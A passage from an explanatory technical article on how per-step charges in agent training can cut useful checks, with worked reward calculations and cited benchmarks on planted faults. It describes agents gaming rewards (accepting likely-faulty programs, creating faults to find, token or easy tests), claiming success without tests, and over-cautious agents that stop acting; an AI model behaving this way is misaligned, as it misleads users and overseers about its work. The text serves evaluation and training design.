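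After an unsuccessful search, this makes accepting attractive even when the program is probably faulty. Let $q$ be the chance that it is correct. Accepting earns $q$ on average. Rejecting without a working counterexample earns at most 0.2, and only if the program is faulty. If wrongly rejecting a correct program earns nothing, accepting is the better choice whenever

$$q > 0.2(1-q)$$

which holds when $q$ is above about 17%. Arbiter can therefore earn more by approving a program that it thinks has a four-in-five chance of being faulty.

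Deng and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.5 for accepting a faulty program, which raises that threshold to about 41%. On the hard part of their benchmark, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that Arbiter accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. The researchers left the penalty out of the final version.

This limit matters more for an agent that fixes bugs than for Arbiter. Most of Arbiter's training programs were faulty, so a good search often found a fault. If only one billing fix in fifty contains a fault, a perfect check earns the reward for finding one only 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, the agent gets no reward for the check and still incurs any step penalty.

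Rewarding an agent for finding faults in its own work also gives it an incentive to write a faulty program, find the fault, collect the reward and then repair the program. Arbiter can't do this because other models and people write the programs it judges. Rewarding one agent for finding another agent's mistakes would help avoid the same problem in a coding system, as long as the two don't share a reward.

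#### Paying for finding the right files

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* applies the same principle to reading. It scores how well an agent finds the relevant files, using an $F_2$ score that combines precision (the share of retrieved files that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant files that the agent retrieved). In its standard form, the score gives more weight to recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

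If both billing files are relevant, reading both scores 1 and reading only one scores 0.56. If only the first file is relevant, reading both scores 0.83. Missing a relevant file lowers the score more than reading an unnecessary one, which suits an agent that reads extra files to be careful.

The score depends on how the developer decides which files are relevant. If the list contains only the files the reference solution changed, the second billing file counts as irrelevant, because the correct fix doesn't change it. An agent would then lose 0.17 for reading that file to check that nothing depended on the old rounding.

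### What the developer has to know in advance

| Design | What the developer needs to know | How an agent can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Charge only errors, or exempt reads | Which errors are mistakes, and which calls only read | Reread freely, and avoid tests that might fail |
| Set a minimum number of calls | How many calls a careful attempt needs | Add calls that serve no purpose |
| Require a particular check | Which check the task needs | Make the check and ignore the result |
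| Penalize acting without the check | Which check each risky action needs | Make a token check, or avoid the action |
| Pay for each check | What the check is worth compared with finishing | Repeat checks, write easy tests, or never finish |
| Pay for what the check finds | How to verify a finding independently | Guess where the reward asks for no evidence, or create faults to find |

Penalizing only errors requires the least work from the developer, so it is a reasonable default where extra reading uses few resources. But it gives the agent no incentive to check beyond what the outcome reward already provides.

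Penalizing skipped checks requires more setup, though perhaps less than it seems. On one set of file tasks, Li and Shi replaced their handwritten rules with three general ones that used only the environment's error codes and a label on each tool, such as "observe", "mutate" or "verify". Training was almost as efficient. On the airline tasks, however, general rules about caution made the agent stop acting, and only rules based on the airline's procedures avoided this problem.

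Verifying what a check finds can take much more work. Arbiter's judge needs a correct solution to each problem, a validator that recognizes legal inputs, and a program that compares outputs. Experienced competitive programmers had to write the validators for the 39 problems in one of the test benchmarks. The billing program may lack the precise rules and known solutions that contest problems have.

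The developer of the account-deleting agent already knows which check to require, so a rule can penalize any deletion that doesn't follow a lookup of the account number. Credit for successful deletions still gives the agent a reason to delete accounts when it should. But if every training request contains the right number, the agent can earn the full reward by doing the lookup and deleting the account whatever the lookup returns. To teach the agent to use the result, the developer has to include some training requests with a wrong number and have the scoring program fail an agent that deletes that account anyway.

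## How can a developer tell whether a charge is cutting waste or caution?

After training an agent with a charge, a developer usually looks at the share of tasks it solves and what it costs to run. Yang and colleagues describe comparing agents' success at the same cost, or their cost at similar success. A careless agent can do well on both when mistakes are rare or the tests miss them. If dropping a check causes one extra failure in every fifty tasks, the agent's success rate falls by 2 percentage points. On a benchmark of 500 tasks where agents solve about 75%, the standard error of the difference between two agents is about 2.7 points, so that loss would be easy to miss.

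### A score that treats most checks as waste

Wang and colleagues' *OTC* paper introduced tool productivity, which divides correct answers by tool calls. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 billing fixes. The careless one reads the first file and edits it. The careful one also reads the second file and runs the tests, which prevents failures in 2% of the fixes.

| | Careless agent | Careful agent |
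|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per fix | 2 | 4 |
| Correct fixes | 980 | 1,000 |
| Tool productivity | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The careful agent gets about half the score because it made 2,000 extra calls to prevent 20 failures. The score would be the same whether each failure was a misspelled comment or a wrong invoice.

If a task takes $T$ calls without the check, the check adds $n$ calls, and skipping it causes a failure with probability $p$, then checking raises productivity only when

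$$p > \frac{n}{T+n}$$

In this example, the check would have to prevent a failure in more than half of all fixes to raise the average score. Even one extra call on a four-call task would have to prevent a failure more than one time in five. A check that finds nothing wrong affects the score in the same way as rereading an unchanged file.

Productivity can rise while accuracy falls. When Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO, the charge lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions by almost five points but raised its productivity by 51%.

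Fang and Sun also use this score. Their school mathematics results work out to about 46 correct answers per tool call with the charge and 1.1 without it. The higher score is fair for problems the model can solve in text. But an agent that stopped looking up account numbers before deleting accounts could score just as high.

### Counting the checks

A developer can count checks directly in the logs, although each count leaves something out.

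| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | File reads divided by file edits | Which files the agent read, and whether it read the same one repeatedly |
| Edits to unread files | Share of edits to files the agent hasn't read | Other files that the edit could break |
| Tests after the last edit | Share of rollouts with at least one test after the final change | Whether the test covers the change, and whether the agent acted on the result |
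| Unsupported claims of success | Share of rollouts that report success without a relevant test of the final version | Agents that skip the test and make no claim |

Reads per edit, the ratio that fell in the Claude Code logs, also depends on how an agent edits. An agent that rewrites a whole file makes one change where another might make five small ones, so its ratio can be higher even if it reads no more. In the same logs, benvanik found that whole-file rewrites rose from 4.9% to 10.0% of changes. A developer can separate rereading from reading new material by counting repeated reads of the same file, as *SWE-Trail* (2026) does.

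Counting edits to unread files requires knowing what the agent has already seen, and logs can be misleading about this. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a file of project rules. One agent received the file in its prompt without a tool call, so it could know the contents without a recorded read. For another agent, the program that analysed the logs marked the file as read in every case, including 36 where it didn't exist.

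#### What counts as a test

*SWE-Trail* counts any executable check after the final edit as verification, while *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) requires a formal test that passes. An agent that finishes editing a billing program, runs it by hand and inspects an invoice has therefore verified its work under the first definition but not the second.

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* also measures an "unproductive tail", the tool calls after the last successful edit or passing formal test. Inspecting that invoice would count towards the tail, so training an agent to shorten it would discourage some of the same checks as training it to maximise tool productivity.

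*MetaCurate* (2026), which selects rollouts for training data, grades testing on a five-point scale. A rollout gets +2 if relevant tests pass after the final edit, +1 if the agent runs only some of the tests, and −1 if it tests early but not after the final edit. It gets −2 if the agent says the work is complete without running a test or build. *FeatureArc* (2026) also records whether the tests cover all the requirements, some of them, or only details of the implementation. This would help catch the easy tests that agents write for themselves, though a test of the right requirement can still check for the wrong answer.

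A simple count of how often an agent runs tests before finishing can also reach its maximum, and it wouldn't show the tests becoming less thorough. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the two agents whose tool calls the author could analyse ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 stages of work. The study also confirmed 13 cases, across all four agents, in which an agent claimed more than it had achieved.

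*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts a claim of verification as supported only if the agent ran a relevant test on the final version of the code. The claim is unsupported without that test even if the fix is correct, because the agent may have been lucky. The study found 22 unsupported claims in 510 complete rollouts of one system and 32 in 510 of another, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer would need many rollouts to detect a modest change in the rate of such rare claims.

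#### More tests don't always mean better work

*CUA-SWE* (2026) studied agents that repair software and can operate it through its graphical interface. On web tasks, agents that rechecked the program after their last edit succeeded 45.8% of the time, against 5.7% for those that didn't. On games, the rates were 16.6% and 12.8%. These figures don't show how much the recheck helped, because an agent that is stuck may run out of time before it has anything worth checking.

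### Planting faults that only a check reveals

A better test uses tasks where skipping the check causes a failure. It compares an agent trained with the charge to one trained without it, as in the controlled comparison described earlier. The developer takes tasks that both agents can solve and makes a second copy of each with one hidden fault.

On the clean copies, an agent that has dropped only wasteful calls and one that has dropped useful checks both make fewer calls and solve as many tasks as before. They differ on the faulty copies, where the first agent still succeeds as often as the agent trained without the charge, while the second fails more often.

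In the billing example, the developer could plant a fault in three ways:

- A colleague's change reaches the file after the agent has read it.
- The editing tool reports success but leaves the file unchanged.
- The request says that no other code uses the rounding function, when the second file does.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes how to make such tasks. The developer finds an assumption that successful rollouts relied on, such as a fixed file path, and breaks only that assumption. The grader's tests stay the same, and the task must still be solvable. *AgentCheck* (2026) applies a similar rule to tool outputs, changing only the response that carries the fault.

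The clean copies also show whether the agent is still wasting effort. *ToolFailBench* (2026) makes this comparison with 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 controls that don't. In the tasks that need a tool, the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model would probably remember. An agent that always calls tools does badly on the controls, and one that never calls them fails the other 750 tasks.

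#### A person who can no longer write the foreword

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests how agents handle false assumptions about the world. One request asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book on programming languages. Tony Hoare would be an obvious choice, but he died in March 2026, after the models' training data ended. A matching question asks directly whether he is alive, to check that the agent can find the fact when told what to look for.

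They keep a request only if the model recommends the person in all three attempts without web search. If the model then leaves the person out when it can search, it has probably discovered the change rather than picked someone else by chance.

GPT-5.4 answered nearly every direct question about deaths correctly at both low and high reasoning effort. On the requests that didn't mention the person, its accuracy fell from 94.5% at high effort to 35.5% at low effort. An ordinary search benchmark, where the model is told what to find, would have shown almost no loss.

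According to the logs, most of the difference came from whether the model looked for the change at all. Across seven models, moving from low to high reasoning effort reduced failures in which the model never looked by 28.9 points and raised accuracy by 28.1 points. Reasoning effort is a setting, not a training charge, but the experiment shows that this kind of test can detect lost checks that direct questions miss.

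#### When the tool says it worked

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) plants wrong tool outputs in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In one version, the agent asks a tool to change a flight reservation. The tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. Reading the reservation again would reveal the fault.

The faulty version ran only if the agent had already solved the clean one. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before relying on the false reply in all 29 runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of 30. GPT-5.6 Terra usually looked, but in 20 of 25 runs it did so only after relying on the reply, for example by telling the customer that the change had gone through. Counting rereads would credit Terra for checks that came too late to prevent the mistake.

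The agent also didn't always act on evidence it had seen. Another fault moved a return flight to a date before the outbound flight, with both dates in the same record, and the agent used the impossible date in all 149 runs. So a developer should record both whether the agent checked in time and whether it then did the right thing, since a charge might affect only the checking.

The tools and prompts have to stay the same too. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, rereads fell from 61 of 115 runs to 18. A developer who changed the tool descriptions along with the charge could mistake a drop like this for an effect of training.

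Both benchmarks tested finished models, so they don't show how a charge during training changes an agent's behavior. A developer can reuse their designs, but should keep the test faults out of training. Otherwise the agent may learn to look for those particular faults and still miss others.

### What extra checking is worth

Planted faults show whether an agent can catch a mistake, but they make faults more common in the test than in real work. So a developer also needs to know how much checking improves results on ordinary tasks. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SWE-VERIFIER* for a different kind of check, in which an outside verifier examines the agent's steps.

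At selected steps, the agent proposes several possible actions, and the verifier chooses which one to carry out. In preliminary tests on 500 real software problems, the researchers used the agent's own model, MiniMax-M2.7, in a separate role as the verifier. With five proposed actions at each selected step, they got these results:

| Steps verified | Share of steps | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
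| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32× |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| Only while testing a fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97× |
| Only when wrapping up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |

The methods clearly differ in cost, but their success rates are too close to rank them. Without a verifier, the agent's success rate varied by about 1.4 points between runs, and each of the other rows is a single run. Still, verifying every step more than doubled the cost for little apparent benefit. The best result came from checking the work when the agent was about to declare it finished.

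The researchers then trained a small verifier to flag steps that needed a closer look. It flagged 3.4% of steps and raised the share of problems solved from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the original cost. With a different agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. These costs exclude the computing needed to run the verifier.

Taken at face value, the first result means that each extra solved problem required the equivalent of about five ordinary attempts. In the preliminary test, verifying every step required the equivalent of about 260 attempts per extra solution. Whether the extra work is worthwhile in either case depends on how much harm an unsolved problem or a faulty fix would do.

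Checking more often could make results worse. On 202 problems where results varied more between runs, the agent solved the most, 72.3%, when one version of the small verifier examined only 0.5% of steps. When that verifier examined every step, the agent solved 67.2%, slightly fewer than it solved without a verifier.

These figures don't measure the value of an agent's own tests, because the verifier evaluates an action before it happens, while running a test or reading a file gives the agent new information. The verifier could approve an edit without information from an unread file. But using the verifier needn't add to the agent's charge, so a developer could have it check the final steps without giving the agent a reason to avoid the check.

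### A procedure for setting the charge

1. **Estimate the real cost of an error.** It helps to express this in extra steps. If a three-step check prevents a wrong invoice one time in fifty, it is worth keeping when a wrong invoice is worse than 150 extra steps. The estimate should cover actions as well as answers. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that outdated information may produce only a wrong sentence in an answer, but can send a payment to the wrong place when an agent acts on it.

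2. **Compute the limit for training.** For this check, the break-even formula gives about 0.0067 per step. The developer should use the failure rate expected late in training, and treat the limit as zero for errors that the training tests don't cover. Planting faults in 10% of the training tasks, with tests that detect them, would raise the unchecked failure rate from 2% to about 12% and the limit to about 0.039. The calculation doesn't hold if training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

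3. **Train agents with several charges below the limit.** One agent should have no charge. Everything else should stay the same, and the developer should repeat the runs.

4. **Test each agent on clean and faulty tasks during training.** Testing only at the end could miss the best point, as it would have in the Arbiter run with a constant length penalty.

5. **Stop where results on the planted faults begin to fall.** The developer should choose the largest charge before that drop, then confirm the choice on a fresh set of faults.

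For facts that can go out of date, the failure rate in these calculations depends on how long ago the agent last checked. *ERRAND* (2026) models the chance that a stored fact is no longer true. Just after a check that confirms the fact, its formula reduces to

$$q(\Delta) = q_\infty\left(1-e^{-\kappa\Delta}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the time since the check, $\kappa$ is how quickly uncertainty returns, and $q_\infty$ is the chance that the checked fact is out of date after a very long time. With $q_\infty = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.01$ per step, the chance that the fact is out of date is 2.4% after five steps and 4.8% after ten. If acting on an outdated fact loses a reward of 1, a three-step recheck at a charge of 0.01 per step becomes worthwhile when that chance passes 3%, which happens between five and ten steps after the check.

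The last two parts of the procedure might produce results like these, which are invented for illustration:

| Charge per step | Calls per clean task | Clean tasks solved | Faulty tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 94% | 81% |
| 0.0007 | 7.1 | 94% | 82% |
| 0.0017 | 6.2 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.0033 | 5.6 | 95% | 71% |
| 0.0067 | 4.8 | 94% | 48% |

On the clean tasks alone, the highest charge would be the best choice, because it almost halves the number of calls without reducing success. The faulty tasks support a charge of 0.0017 instead. With 200 faulty tasks, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 4 points, so the fall from 81% to 71% is probably real, while the fall from 81% to 80% could easily be chance.

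Results can fall at charges well below the calculated limit because the limit uses an average failure rate. The agent may already have learned to skip the check on edits that look safer than average, including some that aren't safe. If results on faulty tasks fall at every charge that saves a worthwhile amount, the developer should drop the general charge for that kind of work, or add a penalty for acting without the check.
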